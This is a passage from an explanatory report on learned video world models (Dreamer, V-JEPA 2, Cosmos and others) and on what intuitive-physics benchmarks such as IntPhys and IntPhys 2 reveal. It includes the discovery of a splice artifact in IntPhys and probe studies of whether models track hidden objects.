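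To outline a ball, the researchers would shift one patch of it slightly and have the network fill in the second frame. The rest of the ball should move with the patch while the table stays put, so the method treats the pixels that move together as the object. On a test of this kind of outlining, the network did nearly as well as several systems trained on human-drawn outlines. The method works well for a ball on a table, but if the ball is in or on a box, nudging the box might move the ball too, and the outline would then include both.

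### Models trained for control

A learned world model can leave out details that don't matter to the task. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, took this idea furthest. According to Zidan and colleagues, it reached superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, by learning a model that predicts only what planning requires. The model predicts the reward, the value of a position and the promising moves, and its latent state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board. If a robot trained this way were rewarded for keeping a ball in a box, its latent state could omit the ball's colour and anything else that had never affected the reward.

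In Dreamer systems up to Dreamer 3, the latent state has two parts, a memory h and a sampled part z. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), one network updates h from the previous state and the action, and a second gives probabilities for z, from which the program draws a value. Together, the new h and z form the next state. A decoder reconstructs the camera image from the state, but standard Dreamer uses the reconstruction only as a training signal, so the program can run the model forward without producing images. Researchers call these runs "imagined".

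Dreamer uses them to train a policy, the network that chooses actions. A reward network estimates the reward at each imagined step, and a value network estimates the total reward still to come. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that combines them:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here r is the predicted reward and v is the value network's estimate. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the imagined run rather than to v. At the end of the run, R is the final estimate.

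Suppose the reward is 1 for every step on which the ball stays in the box, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, and the program imagines two runs of two steps each. In the first, the robot holds the box level. The predicted rewards are 1 and 1 and the value estimates are 8 and 9, so the return is about 8.7. In the second, the robot tips the box. The rewards are 1 and 0 and the estimates are 4 and 0, so the return is 2.8. If the value network's estimate for the starting state was 6, holding the box level went better than expected and tipping it went worse, so training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The predicted rewards come from a network that learned from labelled examples to turn latent states into a number, and the program never evaluates in(ball, box).

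Dreamer 4 replaces the older latent dynamics with a diffusion model, so it also belongs to the generative line. Hafner and colleagues trained it on recordings of people playing *Minecraft*, then improved its policy entirely on gameplay simulated by the model. In the real game, it obtained a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one, but no earlier agent had done so without practising in the game. Dreamer 4 learned to predict blocks and tools from pixels, but its rewards came from event labels already in the recordings, so its goals still came from *Minecraft*'s hardcoded ontology.

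The older design is still in use. *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) describes HYLI, an agent from November 2026 that uses Dreamer 3's world model with a few additions.

### Choosing an action by imagining several

A trained Dreamer policy acts without any search. Other agents use the world model each time they need an action, and V-JEPA 2 became such an agent after a second stage of training. Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video, this time with the arm's movements as an input. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC. To pick up a cup, it needs a photograph of the finished task, which it encodes as a goal. Then it repeats the following steps:

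1. Encode the current camera image.
2. Draw 800 candidate actions at random and predict the latent state that would follow each.
3. Measure how far each predicted state is from the goal state, and keep the candidates that come closest.
4. Draw new candidates near those, and do this for ten rounds in all.
5. Carry out the best action, look at the new image and start again.

The same procedure works with sequences of actions, where the program feeds each predicted state back into the predictor. Errors build up with each step, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

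Assran and colleagues ran the same search with a version of Cosmos that they had fine-tuned on robot video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action with only 80 candidates per round, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds with ten times as many. V-JEPA 2-AC moved a cup to its target in eight out of ten attempts, and Cosmos in none. These results clearly show that planning by generating video is slow. They are weaker evidence about what either model had learned, because Cosmos had fewer candidates and the team that tuned it also developed V-JEPA 2-AC.

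With V-JEPA 2.1 and a faster chip, Mur-Labadia and colleagues could plan eight steps ahead in 14 seconds. The robot arm grasped the cup in eight of ten attempts, only one more than when it planned one step ahead.

The models differ greatly in scale:

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | June 2025 | 1 billion | Over 1 million hours of video, plus 1 million images |
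| V-JEPA 2.1 | March 2026 | 2 billion | 21 million video clips and 142 million images |
| Cosmos, version in the robot test | Early 2025 | 7 billion | 20 million hours of video |
| Aw and colleagues' model | 2026 | Up to 1 billion | 868 hours from cameras worn by young children |
| Dreamer 4 | September 2025 | 2 billion | 2,541 hours of *Minecraft* |

### What is still built in

Aw and colleagues, discussing infants, distinguish innate content, such as a concept of an object, from innate learning machinery, such as an architecture or a training objective. Models without built-in objects have little innate content but plenty of innate learning machinery, although people often describe them as learning from scratch.

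In *LeVJEPA*, Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026) trained a video encoder without V-JEPA's target encoder, predictor or masks. The encoder trains on a whole clip and several crops of it with altered colours. One part of the loss pulls each crop's vector towards the whole clip's vector, and the other prevents collapse by pushing the vectors from many clips towards a Gaussian distribution. With the same videos and number of passes, LeVJEPA roughly matched or beat V-JEPA 2 at recognising objects in photographs, using between 5.6 and 20.8 times less computation. The largest version had only about 300 million parameters. No version predicts the future, so planning would still require adding a predictor.

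LeVJEPA also has priors. If a crop misses the ball, the crop's vector must still match the whole clip's, so training rewards the encoder for either inferring the ball from its surroundings or leaving it out. LeVJEPA extends LeJEPA to video, and in both methods the Gaussian term leaves the axes arbitrary, so no single coordinate has to represent the ball's height.

The best mask depends on the task. V-JEPA hides the same region in every frame because otherwise the predictor could fill the gap from neighbouring frames. LeVJEPA discards 95% of its patches and never fills them in, so hiding the same region in every frame just removes most of the scene. When Kuhn and colleagues tried masking LeVJEPA this way, accuracy on photographs fell from 51% to 40%. But discarding so many patches at random weakened motion recognition unless they trained for longer.

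The frame rate determines which events a model can learn about. A ball can hit a wall and bounce back between two sampled frames, and Garrido and colleagues suspect this is a main reason V-JEPA does poorly on collisions. The choice of videos also matters. They trained V-JEPA separately on each of its three video sources and got high physics scores from two, but not from the third, a collection of short clips of people handling objects.

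For V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues selected YouTube scenes that resembled four existing datasets, mostly of human actions, and set the share of each source by hand. They also repeated each still image 16 times to make a clip, so a quarter of the training samples contained no motion. Mur-Labadia and colleagues regarded this repetition as a mistake and gave images a separate input layer.

V-JEPA 2-AC has a small hardcoded ontology. Seven named numbers describe the robot's hand: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. The cup, the table and everything else in view are represented somewhere in the 360,448 unnamed numbers that encode each frame. The predictor has to infer how the two sets of numbers relate, including which way the robot's "left" points in the camera image. Often the robot's base is out of view, and this direction can't be determined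 from the image. Assran and colleagues therefore moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

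## What do intuitive physics benchmarks show about learned models?

Researchers can test a learned model such as V-JEPA by showing it an impossible event and measuring its surprise. *IntPhys* (2018) turned this idea from infant research into a benchmark for any vision system, hand-engineered or trained, that can give each clip a plausibility score. Its computer-generated clips test three expectations about solid objects: they still exist when out of sight (permanence), they keep their shape (shape constancy) and they move along unbroken paths (continuity). Its training videos show only possible events, so a model can't learn from them what impossible events look like.

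Learned models have done very well on this test, but results from a harder test and the discovery of a flaw in the original videos have since made that performance much less impressive.

### V-JEPA's 98%

In February 2025, Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP, which adds events such as collisions and falls, and 62% on InfLevel, which hides objects for longer. A model that predicts pixels and two multimodal language models that take in video and answer in text did only slightly better than untrained networks.

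The averages conceal large differences between kinds of event. For a closer look, Garrido and colleagues trained a smaller V-JEPA five times and compared it with 20 untrained networks. These are the events on which training made a statistically significant difference:

| Benchmark | Expectation | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86% | 51% |
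| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP | Support | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | Permanence | 71% | 54% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65% | 55% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62% | 54% |
| InfLevel | Permanence | 72% | 53% |

Training made no significant difference to performance on tests of solidity, the expectation that one object can't pass through another, on either GRASP or InfLevel. The same was true of gravity on InfLevel, and of collisions and colour constancy on GRASP. Missing solidity is a problem because the hand-written proof that a ball stays in a closed box depends on it.

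Garrido and colleagues also argued from IntPhys that the method doesn't need a large model or much video, since a model with 115 million parameters beat chance, as did one trained on only 128 hours of video. They reported that the largest V-JEPA matched or outperformed people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, on every property in the benchmark's private test set. These results were a large part of their case that a network doesn't need hardwired core knowledge.

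The evaluation used the amount of past video that gave each model its highest score on each property. This slightly inflates all the scores, but it doesn't explain V-JEPA's lead, because every model was scored this way.

### IntPhys 2

Meta released a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025, aiming for more realistic scenes and longer periods when objects are out of view. The researchers used a game engine to make 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with moving shadows and cluttered backgrounds. In some, the camera turns away from an object and then back.

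The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, which a brick blocks in two of the videos. Whether or not the brick is there, the ball changes course in one video and carries straight on in another. Changing course is possible only with the brick there, and carrying straight on only without it, so a model can't succeed by rating one motion as less plausible in general.

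Most models scored close to 50%:

| Model | What it predicts or outputs | IntPhys 2 | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Latent states | 53.8% | 98.3% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent states | 57.5% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters | Future video | 49.4% | 85.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 53.8% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 53.8% | No score |
| People | Rating from 1 to 4 | 96.4% | No score |

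The scores for people and models come from different procedures. People rated one video at a time, and Bordes and colleagues took the majority verdict of three raters. The video predictors were scored on the easier task of comparing two matched videos. Most models were also run about a dozen times with different settings, and the table gives only the best run. If a model guessed at random on the 506 pairs in the main set, one run would typically score within two or three points of 50%, but the best of twelve independent runs would average about 53.6%. Runs of the same model aren't independent, so this calculation overstates the effect of picking the best one. Even so, a best score of 53.8% is hardly evidence of physical knowledge.

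Later results for V-JEPA 2 support the same conclusion. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested the version with the same encoder size, they chose its settings on a separate set of videos, and it scored 53.8% instead of 57.5%. Bordes and colleagues also ran each model once on 344 held-out videos. V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%, which is within the range expected from chance on a set that small. The answers for those videos are private, and researchers can get a score only by submitting to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*.

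The reason the models fail is less clear. Bordes and colleagues suspect memory, because objects stay out of view for longer than in the older tests. Camera movement can't be the whole explanation, since scores were also near chance when the camera stayed still. A model might predict that objects persist in a bare scene but fail to track them among realistic shadows and textures. In mid-2025, a reasonable reading of the two benchmarks together was that V-JEPA had learned some physics, but not robustly.

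### The seam in the original videos

That reading assumed the 98% was sound. In November 2026, Villar-Corrales and colleagues reported that the original IntPhys clips give the answer away.

Many of the benchmark's impossible clips are splices of two separately rendered possible videos. For example, a clip starts with a video that has one object behind a screen and switches, while the screen is up, to a video that has two, so that one object seems to have turned into two. The physical event should be the only difference between this clip and a possible one. But every render has its own faint noise, which changes a pixel's brightness by one or two levels on a scale of 0 to 255, so the noise changes across the whole picture at the splice.

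To find out how much this gave away, Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a detector that works as follows:

1. Find the first frame at which the two clips in a pair differ.
2. Measure how much the static background changes at that frame, using averages over six frames.
3. Label the clip with the larger change as impossible.

The detector scored 99.8% without representing objects or motion. It missed 12 of 6,480 pairs. In those 12, the two clips are identical or differ only in the last four frames, which none of the models read.

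Models could ignore a shortcut in the videos, but the timing of their prediction errors suggests that they use it. Villar-Corrales and colleagues plotted the prediction error of their own world model, AVJ-WM, and found that it jumped at the splice. In clips with a screen, the splice can come seconds before the screen falls and reveals the impossible result, so the error can jump before the video shows any physical violation.

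They then made a repaired version, IntPhys v1.1, by copying pixels from each possible clip into its impossible partner wherever the corresponding pixels were within three brightness levels of each other. This removes the change in noise and leaves the physical event. The table shows how the scores changed. L, H, g and G are encoder sizes, from smallest to largest.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | IntPhys 2 |
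|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, L | 70.3% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| V-JEPA 2, H | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, g | 64.3% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, G | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

V-JEPA 2.1 was 28 points ahead of the largest V-JEPA 2 on the original videos, but the two were level on the repaired ones. The original comparison between them therefore mostly measured sensitivity to noise.

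The model that scored 98% in 2025 has no published v1.1 score. Villar-Corrales and colleagues list only its published results of 99.7% to 100% under a more forgiving measure, which compares the total surprise for a scene's two impossible clips with the total for its two possible ones. If the impossible clips produce surprise of 5 and 3, and their possible partners 1 and 4, the model gets the second pair wrong, but the scene still counts as correct because the totals are 8 and 5. By this measure, V-JEPA 2.1 also scores 100% on the original videos, with settings that give it 95% on individual pairs. It seems very likely that the 2025 model's score would drop on the repaired videos too.

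To control for superficial cues, Garrido and colleagues tested untrained networks, which scored about 51% on IntPhys. This result doesn't rule out such cues, because the control could catch only those that are obvious without training. An untrained network predicts everything badly, so a tiny change in the background makes no noticeable difference to its error, but the same change stands out for a well-trained predictor, which gets a static background almost exactly right.

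The splice also complicates a common account of why predicting latent states works, which is that V-JEPA's encoder discards unpredictable detail. Removing noise of only one or two brightness levels lowered the model's score by 28 points, so the encoder must have kept at least some of that noise. It may have done so because the noise is the same from frame to frame within a render, which makes it predictable, and the training loss favors keeping whatever is predictable.

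### What is left of the claim

The repaired scores are still well above chance. Most of the models score between 64% and 71%, and with 6,480 pairs, luck accounts for only about 1.2 points above or below 50%. The models learned something about these events without any built-in objects. The H version of V-JEPA 2 scores 83% on continuity, 72% on permanence and only 53% on shape constancy. The continuity score may overstate what the model learned, because in some clips a cube suddenly appears in plain view and then vanishes. A model can detect this by predicting that the next frame will resemble the last one, without remembering anything that is out of view.

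Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2.1 scored 81% on InfLevel's continuity test, while the largest V-JEPA 2 model scored 45%. On solidity and gravity, every model they tested scored within the range expected from guessing. Garrido and colleagues had found the same gap between continuity and the other two tests almost two years earlier with different models, so it is probably real.

The argument against hardwired core knowledge is therefore weaker, though networks can still acquire some expectations about objects from video alone. The near-perfect score that made the argument striking depended on flawed videos, and the finding that 128 hours of training is enough came from the same videos. These results don't show that hardcoded physics would do better, because nobody has published a v1.1 score for a system with a built-in physics engine.

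### Multimodal language models

The 2025 scores for language models are out of date. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite IntPhys 2 scores of 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These figures come from the AI Dashboard of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which runs its own evaluations, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The models had to judge videos without seeing them in matched pairs, a harder task than V-JEPA's. They still score roughly 20 points below people but clearly above chance, while the video predictors apparently score at about chance.

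This is weak evidence about whether models can learn physics from video alone. These models learned their ontologies, but their training data included enormous amounts of text, in which people had already divided the world into balls, boxes and bricks.

Text may also let models answer correctly without working out the physics. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built another benchmark, IntPhys-X, in which a model must match a sound to one of two videos or a video to one of two sounds. On a task where the right answer depends on what an object is made of, Gemini 4 Argon scored 79% on real recordings but 59% on artificial pairs that differed only in material. The researchers suspect that the model relies on how familiar objects usually sound instead of inferring the material from the video and audio.

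The hardest task is a version of the three-cup trick. The model first sees and hears which sound goes with each cup movement. It then gets only the sounds and has to choose the picture that shows where the ball ended up. No model beat chance. Gemini 4 Argon scored 51%, while people scored 84%. Counting sounds doesn't help because the order of the moves matters, so a model has to update the unseen ball's position after every move. A hand-written program with one variable for the ball's position could track it in a few lines, though it would still need to recognise the sounds.

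### Training on what children see

Infants show signs of expecting objects to persist before their first birthday, after far less video than V-JEPA 2 gets. Perhaps they have better training material. To test this, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours from head-mounted cameras. Three children had worn the cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The researchers then compared four models on IntPhys 2:

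| Model | Training video | Score |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 472 hours from children's cameras | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1.73 million hours, mostly from the internet | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | The same children's recordings | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | 128 hours of online tutorials | 0.54 |

Garrido and colleagues had used the last model to show that a week of video is enough. It scored highest here, but all four models scored so close to 0.50 that their order is meaningless.

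Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements. That may be right, but this experiment can't show it, because every model scored near chance and the results therefore can't establish whether one kind of video is better than another. IntPhys 2 could easily have missed a moderate improvement on simple events from training on children's video. Su and colleagues also found that a model's surprise followed nearly the same curve for the possible and impossible videos in a pair, so small fluctuations could determine which video had the higher average surprise.

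Aw and colleagues got a much more encouraging result from 868 hours of similar recordings made by 34 children. Their pixel predictor, which is given one full frame and a few patches of the next, scored close to 100% on most parts of a physics test they designed. In each trial a hand moves one or two objects, and the network has to predict, for instance, whether a block moves when the hand pulls away the object supporting it. V-JEPA 2 did about as well when trained on ordinary internet video, but not when trained on the children's recordings. The learning method therefore made a large difference when the training video was the same. Training their network on 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks.

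The two studies are compatible because they test very different things. Aw and colleagues' test covers less than half a second and never hides an object for long, so it doesn't test object permanence. The pass mark is also low. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is, so a network can pass by moving the right object roughly the right way. Together, the results suggest that a network can learn which things move together when a hand pushes them from a few hundred hours of video recorded from a child's viewpoint. It is still unclear whether a network can learn to keep track of objects that are out of sight from that much video.

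### Probing for plausibility

Besides measuring surprise, researchers can train probes to predict from a video model's internal states whether a clip is physically possible, as two studies from 2026 did.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied three diffusion models, which normally turn noise into video. They ran each model's steps in reverse to turn existing clips into noise, and recorded the network's activity along the way. They then trained simple linear probes on this activity to separate possible clips from impossible ones. Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, probes on the model WAN reached 81%, compared with 71% for probes on the L version of V-JEPA 2.

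This suggests that a video generator can carry information about plausibility even when its own videos break the laws of physics. It also weakens the idea that only models trained to predict latent states acquire such information. A probe on the compressed video that goes into the diffusion network was 50% accurate, so the network itself must make plausibility readable.

But Esmati and colleagues used the original IntPhys, before anyone had reported the splice. The chance-level result for the compressed video doesn't rule out the splice as an explanation. Detecting it requires comparing the background before and after the join, and the noise may shift in a different direction in every clip. A linear probe would probably do poorly at that comparison on its own, but a deep network could compute it and the probe could then decode the result. The InfLevel part of the average doesn't have this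 known problem. Running the same probes on IntPhys v1.1 would show whether the splice explains the IntPhys results.

The second study, *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), trained its probes on 216 clips from the original IntPhys. It then tested how widely the model spreads the information by repeatedly removing the direction in the latent state that the probe relied on and probing again. Accuracy fell to near chance after two or three rounds, which the study takes as a sign that the model's physics signal is concentrated in two or three directions. A learned concept of plausibility might produce a signal this compact, but a signal that only detected a change in background noise would probably be compact too.

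Probes also measure something different from surprise tests. They are trained on labelled examples of impossible clips, which surprise tests never provide. A high probe score shows that some of the network's activity differs consistently between possible and impossible clips, but the network may not use that difference when it predicts what comes next.

### What a pairwise score can establish

If a model's pairwise score is reliably above 50%, some difference between the videos affects its predictions, but researchers still have to show which one. The splice went unnoticed for years in a benchmark whose makers had deliberately matched their clips. One good check is to look at when the surprise occurs, as Villar-Corrales and colleagues did. Another is to render the same scene several times. Bordes and colleagues did this for some scenes in IntPhys 2, with trivial differences such as drifting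 clouds, and found that these differences could change the language models' answers.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of the difference in surprise. A model with surprise of 0.501 for the impossible video and 0.500 for the possible one gets full credit, although that gap is too small to flag an impossible video shown on its own. Bordes and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 and the other predictors performed closer to chance on single videos than on pairs.

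Low scores are ambiguous as well. ADEPT missed an object passing through a wall, even though its physics engine has solidity built in. From that score alone, researchers might have concluded that the system had no principle of solidity. A learned model that scores 50% on IntPhys 2 could likewise lack the relevant expectation, or have it but fail to track the object. Its surprise could also respond to the event but disappear when averaged over a ten-second clip.

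The score also does not show what the model expected instead. If a ball fails to come out from behind a screen, the surprise score may be high because the model predicted a ball, or because it predicted a vague blur that matched an empty floor slightly less well than it would have matched a ball. Benchmarks such as Physion, which Bordes and colleagues describe as a test of physical prediction with rigid bodies, soft bodies and fluids, get closer to measuring what a model expects because they require it to predict what will happen.

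## Do video models remember an object they can no longer see?

*Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing whether a model can tell possible videos from impossible ones does not directly measure whether it still represents a hidden object.

A model's surprise, measured as prediction error, can also depend on something other than whether an event is physically possible. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The sphere then either stopped at platform height, which is possible only with the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only at the gap. In both settings, the largest V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error when the sphere stopped. A researcher who tested only the gap would have concluded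 that the model had learned that objects need support.

Xie and Alanwar therefore examined the prediction itself. In their main test, V-JEPA 2's prediction lost track of a moving ball about a quarter of a second after the ball went out of view. Brief extra training on synthetic scenes changed this without altering the architecture.

### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar call their method a belief probe. It works like this:

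1. They render two clips of a ball moving along a row at constant speed, with up to four other shapes moving elsewhere. The clips are identical until a chosen moment, when the ball carries on in one and vanishes in the other.
2. The encoder receives about four seconds of video, starting half a second before that moment. From then on, the researchers remove every patch along the ball's path, so the input is the same for both clips.
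3. The predictor fills in vectors for the missing patches.
4. The encoder processes each complete clip, which gives one set of vectors for the world with the ball and another for the world without it.
5. The researchers compare the prediction with both sets at the place where the ball should be. They do this for each pair of frames, or every 0.27 seconds.

The comparison gives a signed distance:

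e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, and the other two terms are the encoder's vectors for the two worlds. Suppose the prediction is 52 units from the empty world and 50 from the world with the ball, and the two worlds are 40 units apart. Then e = (52 − 50)/40 = +0.05, and the scene counts as "present". A scene with a negative e counts as "absent".

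Each result is the share of 60 scenes in which the ball counts as present. Random guessing would give 50%, but a model without memory should score much lower, because it would fill the gap with background, which resembles the empty world. Xie and Alanwar measured this baseline with scenes in which they never drew a ball. For comparison, they also scored a simple copy of the encoder's last view of the ball.

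| Ball and model | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, V-JEPA 2 L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving, V-JEPA 2 H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving, V-JEPA 2 g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| Moving, no ball drawn (H) | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Moving, copy of last view (H) | 98% | 100% | 92% | 58% |
| Stationary, V-JEPA 2 L | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Stationary, V-JEPA 2 H | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
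| Stationary, V-JEPA 2 g | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| Stationary, no ball drawn (H) | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| Stationary, copy of last view (H) | 92% | 80% | 98% | 98% |

All three model sizes lost track of the moving ball almost at once, and the largest model did worse than the middle one on the stationary ball. Repeating the last view would have done better. The size of the ball made little difference.

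The drop from 92% to 0% exaggerates the underlying change. For the H version, average e fell from +0.014 to −0.030, but scenes with no ball averaged −0.094, so the prediction still partly reflected the ball. Xie and Alanwar also measured where the prediction lay on a line from the empty world (0) to the world with the ball (1). After about half a second, it was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for the copy.

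The training loss may explain part of this. V-JEPA 2 minimises absolute error, which rewards predicting the median outcome. If a ball has a 40% chance of being at a particular place, the best prediction for that place is close to empty background. When the ball's location is uncertain, a predictor could therefore score "absent" everywhere even if it represents the ball as still existing. This explanation is most plausible for moving balls, and weak for a stationary ball or a ball in a box whose position is visible.

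### When the model does better

The main test differs from V-JEPA 2's training task because it removes one strip partway through a clip and leaves everything else visible. Xie and Alanwar reran it in a form closer to the training task, with a block missing throughout the clip and the ball visible for 2.1 seconds before it entered the block. The H version scored 52% one step after the ball entered and at most 30% after that.

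Next they also removed 90% of the surrounding picture, about as much as is removed in training. The L and g versions still lost the ball, but the H version kept it for 1.1 seconds, with scores of at least 87%. Its predictor can evidently use the past when little else is visible, but it seems to fill the gap from patches of the same moment when many of those are visible.

Another test supports this explanation. The researchers made the ball visible again in the last four frames, so the predictor's input showed it before and after the gap. The score rose only in the step next to the reveal, from 0% to 15%.

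### The gap between encoder and predictor

The encoder is much better than the predictor at representing the ball. A linear probe on its vectors detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball was only eight pixels wide. In other clips, an opaque box closed over the ball and moved away. For the remaining 3.5 seconds of the clip, a probe on the vectors for the closed box was at least 91% accurate at detecting whether it held a ball. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, so this doesn't show that it could carry the information from one clip to the next.

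In a matching test, the box opened after a delay, and the predictor had to fill in what was inside. Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predicted vectors. It found the ball in 2% of scenes after a 0.53-second delay and in none after longer delays.

The predictor's output still contains information about the earlier ball. A new probe, trained on the predicted vectors, could tell scenes with a ball in the box from scenes with an empty box at least 99% of the time. But the predicted vectors lack the pattern that represents a ball in the encoder's vectors. A designer who fitted a probe for in(ball, box) to the encoder's vectors could therefore find that it works on the current camera image but fails on the predictions that a planner would use.

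Ghorbani (2026) gives a related warning in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* about claims that networks "know more than they show". If a probe finds more physics in a network's inner layers than in its output, the information may just be easier to extract from the inner layers. Ghorbani tested models that generate human movement and found that, with equally well-tuned probes, the inner layers added almost no information about balance or flight beyond the model's own estimate.

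Ghorbani also applied one fixed nonlinear step to the compressed video that WAN takes as input, and found information about plausibility there. Esmati and colleagues had found none there with linear probes, so the diffusion network may only make this information easier to read.

### Other kinds of model

VideoMAE, which reconstructs missing pixels, did even worse than V-JEPA 2. Its large version kept information about the biggest ball for about 0.3 seconds, and its smaller versions kept almost none.

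Xie and Alanwar had to test Cosmos differently because the version they used predicts video tokens in order, from earlier tokens only. They hid a ball in a box and, for the moment the box opened, subtracted the log-probability of tokens showing an empty box from that of tokens showing the ball. They then subtracted the same difference for scenes in which the ball had left the frame just as the box closed. A positive result means the model linked the ball to the box.

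The score was +20.7 after about one second and +18.7 after two when the box stayed still, but −2.7 and −10.3 when it moved, so there was no sign that Cosmos predicted the ball would travel with the box. The choice of control matters a great deal. Compared with a box that had never contained a ball, the moving box scored +20.1 after one second, which looks like memory but apparently reflected only the presence of a ball somewhere in the scene. The test used 30 scenes at a lower resolution than Cosmos was trained on.

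Video generators have a similar problem with events that continue out of view. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) describes a test in which, for example, a hand tips the first domino and then something blocks the view while the rest should be falling. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models and found that an object usually returned in the state it left in. These generators often preserve the object, but not the changes it should undergo while out of view. Increasing one model from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters slightly lowered its score for the state of returning objects, from 0.66 to 0.62.

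### What masks and clips teach

Xie and Alanwar continued training V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video with different masks, and the choice of mask changed how the model handled a hidden object.

In three runs with the L version, the researchers removed the same block from every frame, as in the original training. The score for a moving ball after 0.8 seconds rose from 2% to between 82% and 90%, but the score for a stationary ball was still low, at 15% to 37% after about a second. In another run, they mixed in masks that begin partway through a clip and last until the end, along with some synthetic box scenes. The score rose to 100% for the stationary ball but fell to 32% for the moving one. This model had learned to expect hidden objects to stay where they were last visible. When the researchers added a third possible world, in which the ball had stopped at that point, 82% of the model's predictions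 were closest to that world.

The mask can't be the whole explanation. On synthetic scenes of moving objects, every type of mask tested produced similar memory for a moving ball. The original V-JEPA 2 also trained with whole-clip masks but did not remember the ball, so something else about the new training must matter. It could be clip length, the amount of video hidden or the choice of videos, but the experiments don't separate these.

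Training on longer clips does seem to help models use older information. Villar-Corrales and colleagues interrupted a scene with up to 48 seconds of unrelated footage and then returned to it. Even after the longest interruption, their AVJ-WM model's predictions four seconds ahead were 8.4% more accurate if it had seen the scene before. Similar models kept this benefit when trained on 64-second windows but lost it when trained on 10-second windows. AVJ-WM nevertheless scored at chance on the three-cup trick. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that it struggles to link each sound to the right cup movement, since it can evidently use information from that far back.

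*PAN 2* (2026), which describes a world model that generates video, also reports a benefit from training on longer clips. The model's score for keeping objects consistent while they are out of view rose from 86.6% to 91.1% in the training stage that introduced longer clips, then to 93.1% in a later stage that directly rewarded object permanence.

### Installing a prior with synthetic boxes

V-JEPA 2 did not learn to keep a ball inside a visible box with any of the mask types when the training scenes lacked box-specific masks. Xie and Alanwar therefore wrote a program to generate scenes in which a ball enters a box, misses it or leaves it, with random colours, sizes and backgrounds. They froze the H version's encoder and trained only the predictor, for 3,000 steps. The mask covered the inside of the box after the box opened, so the predictor had to fill in the contents.

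Before this training, the score for a ball in a moving box was 5% after half a second and 0% after two seconds. Afterwards it was 100% at every delay up to 2.9 seconds. The score stayed at 0% for boxes that had never held a ball and for balls that had left the frame. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

A prior can therefore come from data instead of architecture. ADEPT keeps track of a hidden ball because its physics engine does, and slot models reserve a slot for it. This predictor has no component for objects, so researchers have no dedicated variable for the ball that they can read or edit. But a person still supplied the rule that balls stay in boxes, by writing it into the program that generates the training scenes.

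When the last four frames showed that the ball was gone, the trained predictor still mostly predicted a ball for the first 1.6 seconds of the gap. That isn't necessarily an error, since the clip doesn't show when the ball vanished. The version trained on ordinary video with masks that start partway through stopped predicting a ball much sooner, and scored 5% by 0.8 seconds.

### The gain on IntPhys

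The box training also raised the H version's accuracy on the original IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%, but Xie and Alanwar's own control experiments make it hard to believe that this gain independently confirms the model had learned permanence. They trained predictors on three other sets of synthetic scenes, without the box masks, and scored them under two rules. One always gives the model two frames of context. The other tries several context lengths and takes the lowest surprise.

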